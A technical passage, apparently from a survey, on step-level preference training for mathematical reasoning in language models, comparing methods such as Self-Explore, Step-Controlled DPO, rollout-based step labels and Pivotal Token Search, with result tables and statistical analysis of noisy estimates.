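Step-DPO needs a judge that can read mathematics. In *Self-Explore*, Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2024) instead used the model's own rollouts to find errors. They began with supervised training on the two datasets' worked solutions, then sampled 100 solutions to each training problem. They trained the original model on the correct ones for one epoch (one pass through the data) and used this second model as both the explorer and the DPO reference model.

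The explorer takes a failed solution and generates four completions from the end of each step. The first step from which none of the four reaches the right answer is the "first pit". Hwang and colleagues use only that step as the rejected text. The chosen text is a complete correct continuation from just before the pit. The search has already produced at least one, because otherwise the previous step would have been the pit. If the pit is the first step of the solution, they use the original correct solution as the chosen text. They discard a failed solution if the search finds no pit.

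A pit is a step from which the model seldom succeeds, which isn't quite the same as a mistake. If a step has value $v$, the chance that all $k$ completions from it fail is $(1-v)^k$. In the baker's failed solution, the value after the wrong division is 0.1, so four completions all fail about 66% of the time. When they do, the search correctly stops there. Otherwise, it usually reaches step 4, where every completion fails, and marks "9 × 3 = 27" as the pit, although the multiplication is right.

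More completions make this worse. With $k=32$, at least one completion recovers from the wrong division about 97% of the time, so the search moves on to the harmless step. Put another way, a step has an even chance of being labeled a pit at a value of about 16% with four completions and about 2% with 32. Hwang and colleagues tried several settings with Mistral-7B, a small general-purpose model:

| Completions per step | GSM8K | MATH |
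|---|---|---|
| 4 | 70.96 | 17.48 |
| 8 | 69.9 | 17.4 |
| 16 | 70.81 | 17.44 |
| 32 | 70.05 | 17.10 |

Increasing the number of completions from four to 32 brought no benefit. On MATH, it moved the average position of the pit from step 1.86 to step 3.13. Hwang and colleagues argue that a step which usually leads to failure is worth discouraging even if the model can sometimes recover from it. On that view, four completions set a sensible threshold on the step value, while the threshold set by 32 is too lenient.

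The average position of 1.86 also means these pairs shared less than one step of reasoning on average. Mistral-7B solved only about 17% of the MATH problems, so it often went wrong almost immediately, which left little shared reasoning to hold constant.

### One step or a whole continuation

The most informative results in *Self-Explore* come from a different model, DeepSeek-Math, which Hwang and colleagues trained on four kinds of pairs:

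| Chosen text | Rejected text | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate correct solution | Separate failed solution | 74.83 | 34.92 |
| Whole correct continuation | First pit only | 78.47 | 37.68 |
| First step of that continuation | First pit only | 75.74 | 35.76 |
| Whole correct continuation | First pit and all later steps | 75.89 | 36.82 |

The first row is ordinary DPO, and the second is Self-Explore, which used almost the same number of pairs. Self-Explore scored 3.6 points higher on GSM8K and 2.8 points higher on MATH. However, the ordinary DPO pairs matched each correct solution with the failed one whose wording differed most from it. Earlier research had recommended this pairing, but it maximizes the incidental differences that branching is supposed to remove.

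The third row is the strictest comparison, one step against one step, as in Step-DPO. It keeps only 25% of the gain on GSM8K and 30% on MATH. On MATH, it beats ordinary DPO by 0.8 points, the same margin Step-DPO achieved with Qwen2-7B-SFT. The exact match is partly luck, since the two experiments used different models and different ways of finding errors, but both suggest that isolating a single step helps a small model only modestly.

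The whole continuation does much better because it contains more correct reasoning to learn from, including the steps that lead to the answer. It also changes the balance of the loss. Suppose the chosen continuation has 150 tokens and the pit has 30. The chosen side then contributes five times as many terms to the gradient, and much of the update makes a correct solution more likely. This is close to supervised training on correct solutions, with an added penalty on one bad step.

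Supervised training alone came close to Self-Explore. Hwang and colleagues sampled 100 answers to each MATH test problem and checked the one the model gave the highest probability. It was correct 38.8% of the time after Self-Explore, 37.6% after supervised training on the model's own correct solutions, and 36.7% after ordinary DPO. Self-Explore's lead was 1.2 points over supervised training and 2.1 over ordinary DPO. One could measure how much the comparison itself contributes by training on the same chosen continuations without the rejected steps.

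Imitation can't be the whole explanation, because the second and fourth rows of the table have the same chosen text. Rejecting everything after the pit, instead of the pit alone, lowered the score by 2.6 points on GSM8K and 0.9 on MATH. Hwang and colleagues had predicted such a loss. Steps after a mistake are often sound, like the baker's "9 × 3 = 27", and training the model to avoid them can make its reasoning less coherent.

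Hwang and colleagues saw a more extreme version of this damage when they included the concluding sentence in the rejected text. The chosen side of a pair would contain "The answer is X" and the rejected side "The answer is Y". Models trained on such pairs often contradicted themselves at the end, giving an answer unrelated to their reasoning. They therefore cut the conclusion and the end-of-response marker from every rejected sample.

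The best of the four designs is therefore a poorly controlled comparison. The chosen side is a complete solution and the rejected side is a single line, so they differ in length and only the chosen side reaches an answer. They also come from different models, since the first model wrote the failed solutions and the explorer wrote the continuations. The strict version is the right design for measuring which next step is better, but for training, a good demonstration of how to finish the problem seems to help more than the cleaner comparison.

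The scores are the best that Hwang and colleagues obtained over several epochs and learning rates, which tends to inflate them. On GSM8K, the last two rows differ by only two questions. But the full method beats both alternatives on both tests, and with Mistral-7B, branched pairs also beat ordinary ones under two losses other than DPO. The search took only 2.7 of the 41.2 GPU hours in the full procedure, while DPO training took 20.

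### Whose rollouts to use

Since the pit depends on what the explorer can do, Hwang and colleagues also tried using other models to explore. They trained Mistral-7B on 5,800 of its failed solutions, which different models had searched and completed:

| Source of pairs | GSM8K |
|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO pairs | 66.64 |
| DeepSeek-Math | 66.79 |
| Mistral-7B before training on its own solutions | 67.70 |
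| Mistral-7B after that training | 68.46 |
| GPT-4 | 69.14 |

Although DeepSeek-Math solved more problems than Mistral-7B, Mistral-7B was the better explorer for its own training. A stronger solver can recover from steps where the model in training would fail, so it places the pit too late for that model. DeepSeek-Math's continuations are also less like the text Mistral-7B would produce, which is the explanation Hwang and colleagues favor.

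GPT-4 tended to point out the error rather than continue from it, so Hwang and colleagues asked it to find the first wrong step and write a correct continuation in the style of the earlier steps. This gave the best score, whereas in *Step-DPO* GPT-4's corrections did worse than the model's own steps. But Lai and colleagues changed only who wrote the chosen step, while Hwang and colleagues also changed who found the error. GPT-4 may have placed the branch points better, which could have outweighed its less familiar wording. Both score differences are under one point, so neither experiment settles whether GPT-4's corrections are better than the model's own.

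Training on branched pairs also made the model's solutions less varied. On MATH, when the final answer was the most common one among several samples, the supervised model overtook Self-Explore at six samples. Ordinary DPO also reduced variety, so this effect isn't specific to branching.

### Starting from a correct solution

Lu, Zhou and colleagues (2024) reversed the procedure in *Step-Controlled DPO*. They started with a correct solution, picked a random step, and had the model continue badly from there. The rest of the original solution became the chosen text, and a continuation that reached a wrong answer became the rejected text. The loss covered everything after the branch in both the chosen and rejected texts.

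To produce mistakes, Lu and colleagues raised the sampling temperature, which makes sampling more random. A temperature of $T$ raises every token's probability to the power $1/T$ and rescales the results to add up to one. If the correct token has a probability of 90% and a wrong one has 10%, the wrong token's probability rises to 12% at a temperature of 1.1 and 17% at 1.4. Keeping the temperature high from the start produced garbled text, which is useless as an example of bad reasoning. They therefore began at 1.1 and added 0.05 with each step, up to a limit of 1.4. They repeated this until a continuation ended in a wrong answer.

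They mixed these branched pairs with ordinary pairs of complete solutions, which they describe as teaching the general form of a solution. Unlike the branched pairs, these also carry a signal about how a solution should begin. For their own Mistral-7B model, the mixture contained about 12,000 ordinary pairs and 18,000 branched ones. Adding branched pairs also increases the amount of training data, so Lu and colleagues included a second DPO baseline with as many ordinary pairs as the whole mixture. Each cell in the table gives the GSM8K score followed by the MATH score:

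| Starting model | Before | DPO | DPO, equal data | Step-Controlled DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Ours | 76.8 / 43.2 | 78.8 / 45.1 | 79.0 / 45.7 | 80.1 / 47.7 |
| MetaMath-Mistral-7B | 77.7 / 28.2 | 81.0 / 28.7 | 81.4 / 29.0 | 81.7 / 29.3 |
| MathCoder-Mistral-7B | 78.1 / 39.3 | 79.2 / 42.9 | 78.3 / 41.1 | 80.4 / 43.3 |

The mixture had the highest score in all six comparisons, but for MetaMath-Mistral-7B its lead over the equal-data baseline was only 0.3 points on each test. For MathCoder-Mistral-7B, the MATH score was 1.8 points lower with more than twice as many ordinary pairs. Either the extra pairs harmed this model or results vary by a point or two between runs. Lu and colleagues give no error bars because repeated training would have cost too much, and chance could explain most of the individual leads.

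They repeated the comparison with a 20-billion-parameter model on five tests, three of them in Chinese. The mixture scored highest on all five. It beat the better DPO baseline by 0.3 to 0.5 points on four tests and by 4.4 points, or 11 questions, on the fifth, MGSM-zh. The consistency across models and tests is better evidence than any single margin, and it suggests that the branched pairs give a real but usually small benefit.

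The method worked less well on solutions that contained only code. It needs text that divides into reasoning steps, such as prose or prose mixed with code.

### What the prefix has to be

Each method depends on the prefix being sound, and checks this in a different way:

| Method | Source of the prefix | Evidence that it is sound |
|---|---|---|
| Step-DPO | Failed solution, up to the first error | A person or GPT-4 approved every step |
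| Self-Explore | Failed solution, up to the first pit | At least one of four completions succeeded |
| Step-Controlled DPO | Correct solution, up to a random step | The solution's final answer is right |

In Step-DPO, if GPT-4 overlooks an early mistake, the "correct" steps include it, and a successful continuation has to correct it. Self-Explore accepts a step if at least one of four completions from it succeeds, so a prefix can contain an error that the explorer sometimes repairs.

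Lu and colleagues tested their assumption by checking 369 steps from 87 solutions with correct answers, and found two wrong steps. Ding and colleagues found unreliable reasoning far more often, in 20% to 40% of responses with correct answers, but the figures aren't directly comparable because one counts steps and the other responses, and the models and judges were different. Lu and colleagues had also discarded solutions containing words such as "error" or "apologies", which removed many visible detours. Their low rate may not carry over to harder problems or longer responses.

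The methods also differ in which mistakes they teach the policy to avoid. Step-DPO and Self-Explore branch where the policy failed under ordinary sampling, while Step-Controlled DPO branches anywhere and raises the temperature to force an error. After the baker's first line, a high temperature might produce "72 − 40 = 22", a slip that this policy never makes at its normal temperature. A pair built from that slip is valid but teaches the policy little. The continuation may also get the subtraction right and go wrong two lines later, so that the rejected text includes a correct step.

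Still, inducing errors has the practical advantage of needing neither a judge nor rollouts from every step. It also makes the existing text the chosen side and the new text the rejected side, the reverse of the other two methods. In all three methods, the two sides pass through different filters, which can bias the comparison even when the prefix is perfect.

### Beyond the first error

Later researchers kept the branched pair but questioned the focus on a single wrong step. In *Full-Step-DPO* (2025), Xu, Mao and colleagues criticize Step-DPO for ignoring all the other steps and relying on people or GPT-4 to find the error. They train a process reward model on data the model generates itself, and use its scores to weight every step in the solution. *CPL* (2024) argues that methods built around the first error explore too few possible lines of reasoning, though it acknowledges that their preferences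 may be more accurate. It weights pairs by estimated advantage, so a pair counts for more when the decision matters more. *GPO* branches at steps it estimates to be critical, whether or not they contain a mistake. It scored higher than plain DPO on each of seven tests.

Replacing GPT-4 with an automatic method is now common, but locating an error precisely remains hard. *Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) includes a version of Step-DPO in which a process reward model labels the steps, with labels based on at least eight completions per step. The ProcessBench benchmark tests whether a model can identify the first wrong step in a solution or recognize that there isn't one. In *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026), a reward model trained on automatically generated pseudo-labels did very poorly on this benchmark, and the best overall result came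 from a model trained with additional large-scale step annotations. Labels good enough to improve a policy on average may therefore still misplace many branch points.

The idea of a first error also assumes that errors are final. Hwang and colleagues define a pit as irreversible, which suited the short solutions of 2024. But reasoning models, which write long responses before they answer, often go back and revise earlier steps. *Beyond the First Error* (2025) therefore labels the later steps too. A step that builds on a mistake counts as wrong, while one that corrects the mistake or starts a new, error-free approach counts as right. A method that ignores everything after the first error would never use these corrections in training.

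Self-correction also makes the rollout test for a pit less reliable. If the model makes a mistake, notices it and reaches the right answer, the rollout counts as a success for the mistaken step. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) uses a language model to detect such reversals and counts those rollouts as failures for the step they corrected. Whether to count them this way depends on the purpose. If a policy reliably repairs a mistake, making it does little harm, so the step's high value is correct. But someone who wants every line to be correct would still reject the step.

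Researchers disagree about how often reasoning models correct themselves. *First Try Matters* (2025) separated a model's reasoning up to its first candidate answer from the reflection that followed, and found that the reflection mostly confirmed the answer. Late corrections may therefore be too rare to change many labels. But the paper counts repairs made before the first candidate answer as part of the forward reasoning, and those repairs matter most for a branch in the middle of a solution.

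Software agents, which carry out tasks by searching, clicking or typing, have more obvious ways to recover. An agent that sends a poor search query can send a better one. *PRO-Step* (Kim, Lee and Kim, 2026) therefore keeps judging an agent's steps after the first bad one instead of discarding the rest.

With agents, a branch can also be found in existing attempts instead of generated. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a web agent with an automatic checker that passes or fails each action. The method looks for two attempts that reached the same page with the same goal and then acted differently, such as setting a priority field to "High" in one and "Low" in the other. The passing action becomes the chosen text, and the input is the page and the goal. The two attempts may have reached the page by different routes, so they share a state rather than a full history. That is enough if nothing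 outside the recorded state affects what should happen next, but a form filled in wrongly three pages earlier could.

Step-DPO aims to start every comparison from correct work, so its pairs give little guidance on what to do after a mistake. *EvoCUA* (2026), on agents that operate a computer, adds pairs for that situation. It compares a failed attempt with a successful one to find the wrong action, then builds one pair at that point, with a corrected action as the chosen response. A second pair starts from the state after the mistake. In its chosen response, the agent notices the error, stops and makes a new plan, while in the rejected response it continues as if the mistake had not happened.

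## Scoring a step by rollouts

Self-Explore located mistakes by running the model forward from each step and counting correct answers. Many other methods use the same measurement to place a branch point, rank siblings or train a model that scores steps. The measurement requires only a way to check final answers, not a judge who can follow the mathematics. But a handful of rollouts gives only a rough estimate, and a wrong step can still lead to a right answer.

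### The estimate and its error

Suppose the policy succeeds with probability $v$ from some point in a response. We run $N$ independent rollouts from there, and $K$ of them reach the right answer. The Monte Carlo estimate of the value (Monte Carlo means estimating by random sampling) and its standard error are

$$\hat v=\frac{K}{N},\qquad \text{SE}(\hat v)=\sqrt{\frac{v(1-v)}{N}}$$

The estimate is right on average, and the standard error tells how far off it typically is. The standard error is largest when $v$ is 0.5, and halving it takes four times as many rollouts.

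If the policy succeeds 30% of the time from a given step, each rollout fails with probability 0.7, so four rollouts all fail with probability $0.7^4$, or about 24%. A rule that rejects any step with no successes in four rollouts, like the one in Self-Explore, would therefore reject this step about a quarter of the time.

Comparing two points is harder because both estimates contribute error. If the true value is 0.5 at both points and each gets 20 rollouts, the standard error of the difference is $\sqrt{2\times0.25/20}$, or 0.16. A gap of 0.2, or four successes, is only 1.3 standard errors. Two such points differ by at least that much 27% of the time, although the usual normal approximation puts the chance at about one in five.

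| Rollouts per point | Standard error at 0.5 | No successes when the value is 0.3 | Gap of 0.2 or more when both values are 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.25 | 24% | 73% |
| 8 | 0.18 | 6% | 45% |
| 20 | 0.11 | 0.1% | 27% |
| 64 | 0.06 | almost never | 3% |

### Turning rollouts into labels

*Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) used rollouts to label training data for a process reward model, a job that had previously required human annotators. A model called the completer wrote eight endings from each step of a solution, and a program compared their final answers with the known one. The paper defines a hard label, which is 1 if any ending is right and 0 otherwise, and a soft label, which is the fraction of endings that are right.

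They labeled about 170,000 solutions to GSM8K problems and 270,000 to MATH problems this way. Reinforcement learning with the resulting step scores raised Mistral-7B from 77.9% to 84.1% on GSM8K and from 28.6% to 33.0% on MATH. The model reached 81.8% and 31.3% when trained with a reward model that scored only whole solutions.

To check the labels, Wang and colleagues marked 160 GSM8K steps by hand. With a 70-billion-parameter completer and four endings per step, the hard labels matched the manual ones 86% of the time, with a margin of error of about 5 points because the sample was small. For older methods that compared each step with reference solutions, the match rate was 61% to 76%.

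Adding endings made the hard labels less accurate, because a single lucky ending is enough for a label of 1. Self-Explore's search for pits uses the same rule. The soft labels moved closer to the human ones with more endings.

A hard label also discards the number of successful rollouts, which indicates how reliable the label is. *Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models* (2026) treats this number as a binomial draw and shows that positive labels based on few successes are the least reliable. Suppose each rollout succeeds with probability 0.7 after a correct step and 0.1 after a wrong one. With eight rollouts, exactly one success is about 300 times as likely after a wrong step as after a correct one, yet the hard label is positive. Exactly four successes are about 30 times as likely after a correct step as after a wrong one. The paper therefore measures the reliability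 of a response's labels by the average success rate of its positive steps.

### Pivotal Token Search

A step can contain dozens of tokens, and sometimes one of them determines the outcome. Abdin, Eldan and colleagues (2024), in *Phi-4 Technical Report*, looked for such *pivotal tokens* to make training pairs for phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter Microsoft model. Measuring the chance of success after every token would take a lot of compute, because each rollout has to finish the response. For a single 500-token response, 64 rollouts from each position would generate about eight million tokens.

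Their method, Pivotal Token Search, splits the response recursively:

1. Start with a complete response to a question whose answer is known, and treat it as one segment.
2. Estimate the chance of success at the beginning and end of the segment. If the two estimates differ by less than a threshold, $p_{\text{gap}}$, stop.
3. Otherwise, split the segment in two and repeat the comparison on each half.
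4. If a segment has shrunk to one token and the change still reaches the threshold, keep that token as pivotal.

The search splits each segment where the running sum of token log-probabilities reaches half the segment's total, so a long run of predictable tokens has little effect on where the split falls. If the halves were equal in length, nine rounds of splitting would isolate one large jump in a 500-token response. But the search can miss pivotal tokens. If one token raises the chance of success by 0.3 and a later one lowers it by 0.3, the chance is the same at both ends of the segment and the search stops. Abdin and colleagues acknowledge that the search finds every pivotal token only if the chance of success moves mostly in one direction.

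Each pivotal token gives a DPO pair. The input is the question and all the text before the token. The chosen output is a single token that raises the chance of success, and the rejected output is a single token that lowers it. Both can come from rollouts that the search has already generated at that point. Since each output is only one token, the loss can't depend on any later phrasing.

Abdin and colleagues used only questions with a success rate between 20% and 80%, because pivotal tokens are rare in very easy and very hard ones. This follows from how values are related. The value of a prefix $p$ is the average of the values after each possible next token $t$, weighted by the token's probability:

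$$v(p)=\sum_t \pi(t\mid p)\,v(p,t)$$

Suppose the policy solves a question 5% of the time. At most one response in five can reach a point where the chance of success is 25%. If more did, a quarter of them would succeed, and the overall rate would be above 5%.

In the report's main example, GPT-4o works on a problem about two cubic equations. The task is to find the constant term $t$ of $x^3+rx^2+sx+t=0$, which equals minus the product of the roots. After the words "corresponds to the", GPT-4o continued with "product" 66% of the time and "negative" 31% of the time. The token "negative" raised the chance of success from 42% to 93%. By the averaging rule, the other tokens at that point must have led to success only about 19% of the time, presumably because the solution then tended to omit the minus sign.

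Soon afterwards, GPT-4o began writing out the product of the roots, and the opening token "(a" lowered the chance of a correct answer from 0.95 to 0.71. The solution still reached the right answer, so if ordinary DPO used it as a chosen response, training would reward "(a" as well as "negative". It would push especially strongly toward "(a", because the model had given that token a probability of only 0.12.

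Pivotal tokens often aren't mistakes. In one pair from the report, for an equation with fractions, the chosen token begins "cross-multiplying" and the rejected one begins "multiplying both sides by" the denominators. Both methods are valid, but the model reached the right answer more reliably with the first. A method like Step-DPO, in which a judge looks for the first error, could not produce this pair.

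### False alarms

Abdin and colleagues write that the splitting procedure "only finds pivotal tokens", which would be true if it used exact probabilities. In the cubic example the probabilities are nearly exact, because the chance of success at each token is estimated from 529 rollouts. The jump at "negative" is about 20 standard errors, and would still be about four with 20 rollouts per point. Estimates of smaller changes are much less reliable. The description of the search doesn't give the threshold or the number of rollouts used to make phi-4's training data. With a threshold of 0.2 and 20 rollouts per point, a single comparison between two points that both have a 0.5 chance of success would produce a false alarm 27% of the time, as calculated above.

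One unlucky batch of rollouts can also make the splitting procedure identify two false pivotal tokens. Suppose the true value is 0.5 throughout a passage, but the estimate at one split is 0.75. The value then appears to rise before the split and fall after it, so the procedure divides both halves to locate the changes. If the new estimates are close to 0.5, the changes appear to occur right at the original split, so the token just before it looks good and the token just after it looks bad. Storing estimates for reuse, which the report recommends for efficiency, leaves the bad estimate uncorrected.

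Ko, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Cliff Tokens*, tried to screen out this noise with a significance test. They ran 64 rollouts after each token in 1,610 responses by seven small models, apart from passages where the success rate had already stayed at zero for 20 tokens. This took 4,047 GPU-hours. If $\hat v_{t-1}$ and $\hat v_t$ are the estimates before and after a token, it counts as a *cliff token* when

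$$\hat v_{t-1}-\hat v_t>0.1+1.645\sqrt{\frac{\hat v_{t-1}(1-\hat v_{t-1})}{64}+\frac{\hat v_t(1-\hat v_t)}{64}}$$

The required drop ranges from 0.18 to 0.24, depending on the two estimates. Ko and colleagues found 709 cliff tokens. When they replaced the 0.1 in the formula with 0.2, only 202 remained.

The test limits the error rate for each token, but a response has hundreds of tokens. When the true value is 0.5, a token that doesn't change it passes the test about 0.3% of the time, so 500 such tokens would include one or two false cliffs.

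The averaging rule lets us count some of the false alarms. If the policy produces a token with probability $q$, the value before the token is $q$ times the value after it plus $(1-q)$ times the average value after the alternatives. The token therefore can't change the value by more than $1-q$. Depending on the model, 9% to 48% of cliff tokens had a probability above 99%. The true drop at these tokens can't exceed 0.01, so the measured drops of 0.18 or more must be sampling error. Based on the paper's percentages, about 207 of the 709 cliff tokens (29%) are false alarms of this kind, and there may be others among the less probable tokens.

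Ko and colleagues instead interpret these near-certain tokens as a "deterministic" type of failure that is hard to train away because the model favors the token so strongly. In their main training experiment, pairs built from these tokens helped less than pairs built from other cliff tokens. One would expect the same result if most of the drops weren't real.

They also remeasured the drop at the first cliff token in each failed response that had one, using fresh rollouts from just before and just after the token. Every original drop was at least 0.18, so the new averages should be at least that large if the original estimates were accurate. On 100 problems from MATH500, a subset of MATH, four of the seven models had average drops of only 0.09 to 0.15. On GSM1K, a newer test modeled on GSM8K, two of the seven fell below 0.18. The three Llama models had larger average drops, 0.20 to 0.37 on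 the two tests, and the smallest shares of near-certain cliff tokens. The average drop across all 231 responses was about 0.24, which means many of the cliff tokens are real.

Two checks that take little compute would catch many of the false candidates. With a threshold of 0.2, a search can discard any token that had a probability above 0.8, since such a token can't have changed the value by 0.2 or more. It can then remeasure the remaining candidates with new rollouts before making pairs from them.

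Low probability alone doesn't make a token pivotal, though. *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (2026) examined the first token of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's responses to GSM8K problems. Across the 20 most likely first tokens, probability fell steeply but the rollouts' success rate hardly changed. Token probabilities can therefore rule out candidates, but finding the pivotal tokens still takes rollouts.

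Ko and colleagues tested whether they could measure less often. Comparing estimates four tokens apart detected only 41% of the cliff tokens, and comparing them 32 tokens apart detected 35%. They conclude that the chance of success often drops and recovers within a short stretch, so any search that compares the ends of long segments would miss such drops. However, most of the loss had already occurred at a spacing of four tokens. A false cliff caused by one low estimate would usually disappear at that spacing too, so noise probably explains part of the result.

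### Whether single-token pairs help

Phi-4 went through supervised training and then two rounds of DPO. The first round used about 250,000 pairs, nearly all of them from Pivotal Token Search. More than half came from multiple-choice questions and about 77,000 from mathematics. The second used about 850,000 pairs of complete responses, which GPT-4o had scored for accuracy, style and detail. Abdin and colleagues tested the model after each stage and also trained a version that skipped the pivotal-token round:

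| Test | After supervised training | Pivotal pairs only | Ordinary pairs only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 77.1 | 80.5 | 77.6 | 80.4 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 47.3 | 53.6 | 52.4 | 56.1 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 79.5 | 81.6 | 81.5 | 82.6 |
| ArenaHard (chat, judged by GPT-4) | 56.7 | 66.5 | 69.8 | 75.4 |

On MATH, the pivotal pairs added 3.4 points and the ordinary pairs added 0.5. The gains on GPQA were much closer, at 6.3 and 5.1 points. ArenaHard improved more with ordinary pairs, which isn't surprising since one GPT-4 model supplied the labels and another judged the test.

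These results support phi-4's recipe as a whole, but they don't isolate the effect of using single tokens, because the two sets of pairs also differed in their questions and kinds of label. The labels for the pivotal pairs depended on known answers, while a judge ranked the responses in the ordinary pairs, many of which included responses by other models. A fairer baseline would use complete responses to the same questions, with a program checking the answers.

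Ko and colleagues made that comparison using the GSM8K training problems. Ordinary DPO paired a correct response with an incorrect one, both sampled from the model in training. Single-token DPO rejected a cliff token and chose an alternative from the model's ten most likely tokens at that position, provided that 64 rollouts showed no such drop after it. Each cell below gives the GSM8K score followed by the MATH500 score:

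| Model | Before | Ordinary DPO | Single-token DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 82.2 / 48.1 | 83.2 / 47.6 | 84.5 / 50.5 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 39.3 / 25.4 | 40.8 / 27.5 | 45.6 / 28.1 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 61.5 / 51.6 | 63.0 / 52.6 | 65.6 / 54.5 |

Single-token DPO did better in all six comparisons, even though its loss covered only 1% to 3% as many tokens. This is stronger evidence for the idea than phi-4's own ablation. But the reduction applies only to the training step, since finding the tokens took rollouts from every position in thousands of responses.

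Another method in the same experiment, cDPO, did about as well as single-token DPO. It trains on complete responses but weights each token of the rejected one by a learned estimate of how much it contributed to failure. It scored slightly higher on GSM8K with two of the three models and slightly lower on MATH500 with all three. Much of the benefit may therefore come from concentrating the loss on the tokens that most affect the outcome, which doesn't require a branched pair.

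### Whose chance of success

A step's score depends on the policy that completes the response, including its temperature and length limit. Ko and colleagues let models write up to 8,192 tokens when first answering AIME problems, but stopped the rollouts at 4,096. A step that led to a correct solution too long for the rollout limit would count as a failure.

Changing the completer can change a step's label from good to bad, or from bad to good. A weak completer may fail after a correct step because the rest of the problem is too hard for it, while a strong one may fix an earlier mistake and still reach the right answer. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* treats both as labeling errors because the goal is to judge whether the step itself is correct.

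Wang and colleagues found that larger completers gave labels closer to the human ones, and that training the completer on the questions it would label also helped considerably. But Hwang and colleagues got better results when Mistral-7B explored its own failed solutions than when a stronger solver explored them. These findings are compatible because Wang's group wanted to know whether a step was correct, while Hwang's group wanted to know where one particular model tended to fail.

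The second question is usually the relevant one for preference training, but its answer changes as the model learns. If further training makes the model as reliable at multiplying both sides by the denominators as it is at cross-multiplying, the pair that favors cross-multiplying no longer improves the model's accuracy and only pushes it toward one valid method over another.

### Right answers from wrong reasoning

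A rollout counts as a success if its final answer matches, regardless of the reasoning that led to it. This problem is clearest on multiple-choice questions, where a completer guessing among four options is right a quarter of the time. If a step is labeled positive whenever any of eight rollouts succeeds, a useless step that leaves the completer guessing gets a positive label 90% of the time. Comparing success rates, as Pivotal Token Search does, is less vulnerable to this because guessing raises both rates.

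The value can also fall where there is no error. In one AIME solution by Qwen3-4B, the chance of success dropped from 0.69 to 0.34 at one token and from 0.44 to 0.16 at another. The error, a miscalculated 443, was at neither token. The model then wrote "But wait" and began correcting its arithmetic, and the chance rose to 0.80. Ko and colleagues found that 32% of responses with a cliff token still ended in the right answer, although some of those cliffs will have been false alarms.

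The most detailed comparison of rollout labels with other labels is by Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*. They labeled the steps of 860,000 responses by rollouts, with eight completions per step and a positive label for any success. They then had a language model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, read and label the same responses. A third dataset, PRM800K, contained human labels for about 264,000 other samples. They trained a process reward model on each dataset and tested how well it found first errors on ProcessBench:

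| Source of labels | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts | 74.0 | 47.3 | 19.4 | 19.8 | 40.1 |
| Judging model | 60.9 | 49.5 | 39.4 | 36.1 | 46.5 |
| People | 68.2 | 62.6 | 50.7 | 44.3 | 56.5 |

Each score combines accuracy on faulty solutions with accuracy on correct ones. Rollout labels were the best of the three on grade-school problems and by far the worst on the two olympiad-level sets. On Omni-MATH, the model trained on them found the first error in only 12% of the faulty solutions and accepted only 54% of the correct ones, compared with 95% for the model trained on the judge's labels. A likely reason is that all eight rollouts often fail from a correct step in a hard problem, so the step gets a negative label. The human labels came from different solutions, so their advantage may partly reflect the data, but the rollout and judge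 models differ only in their labels.

Rollouts and the judge often disagreed. Zhang and colleagues kept only the responses for which both methods put the first error in the same place, which left about 40%. Training on this smaller set worked about as well as training on all of the judge's labels, and much better than training on all of the rollout labels.

They also tried requiring more successes for a positive label, and every increase made the results worse. A step may have few successes because it is wrong, or because it is right but the rest of the problem is hard. A stricter rule removes some of the wrong steps from the positive labels, but it also mislabels correct steps when the rest of the problem is hard. The labels based on few successes can therefore be unreliable even though excluding them makes the results worse.

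The order changed when Zhang and colleagues used the reward models to pick the best of eight responses and checked only the final answer. Averaged over seven tests, rollout labels came first at 65.9%, followed by the judge's labels at 65.3% and the human labels at 64.9%. The differences are small, and taking the most common answer beat all three, at 66.2%. Still, rollout labels did no worse than the others when only the final answer counted, which fits what they measure.

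Training on rollout labels made reward models much worse at detecting bad reasoning in solutions with right answers. ProcessBench includes 521 such solutions, most of them to olympiad-level problems. A reward model trained on Math-Shepherd's rollout labels found the faulty step in 3.8% of them, averaged over the four sets, compared with 38.2% for the one trained on human labels. Zhang and colleagues had people check correct-answer responses from Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct and found that flawed reasoning became more common as problems got harder, so rollout labels are least trustworthy on hard problems, where a policy most needs guidance.

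Models that judge steps by reading them have an advantage here, and it grows as they improve. In the same study, GPT-4o averaged 61.9 on ProcessBench by reading the solutions, and o1-mini, an early reasoning model, averaged 87.9. A good judge can tell that a step is wrong even when the final answer is right. But reading wouldn't reveal that a particular model does better with cross-multiplying than with another valid method, because that depends on how the model continues after the step.

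## Drawing preference pairs from search trees

Rollouts from one branch point score the steps available there, while a search tree covers many branch points in a single run. Each node is a prefix, and each edge is a step. The search keeps extending the more promising branches, and once it stops, any node with two or more children can supply a preference pair. Joppen and colleagues used comparisons to guide a tree search. The methods below instead build the tree using numerical scores and then extract comparisons from it.

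### Growing the tree

*Monte Carlo Tree Search Boosts Reasoning via Iterative Preference Learning* (Xie, Goyal and colleagues, 2024) uses the search procedure from AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess and Go. The search stores an estimated value $Q(s,a)$ for every step $a$ that can follow a prefix $s$, and counts its visits $N$ to each prefix. Each iteration has three stages.

The first is selection. Starting from the prompt, the search moves down the tree, and at each node it takes the step with the highest score

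$$Q(s,a)+c\,p(a\mid s)\,\frac{\sqrt{N(s)}}{1+N(s')}$$

Here $s'$ is the prefix after adding step $a$, and $c$ is a constant. The factor $p(a\mid s)$ is the policy's probability for the step, reduced for long steps. The first term favors steps that have done well so far. The second favors steps that the policy finds likely and the search has rarely tried. With invented values for the baker's third line, four visits to the prefix and $c=1$, the scores are:

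| Third line | Q | p | Visits | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 ÷ 4 = 8 bags | 0.8 | 0.5 | 3 | 1.05 |
| 32 ÷ 4 = 9 bags | −0.6 | 0.3 | 1 | −0.3 |
| 32 × 0.75 dollars | 0 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.4 |

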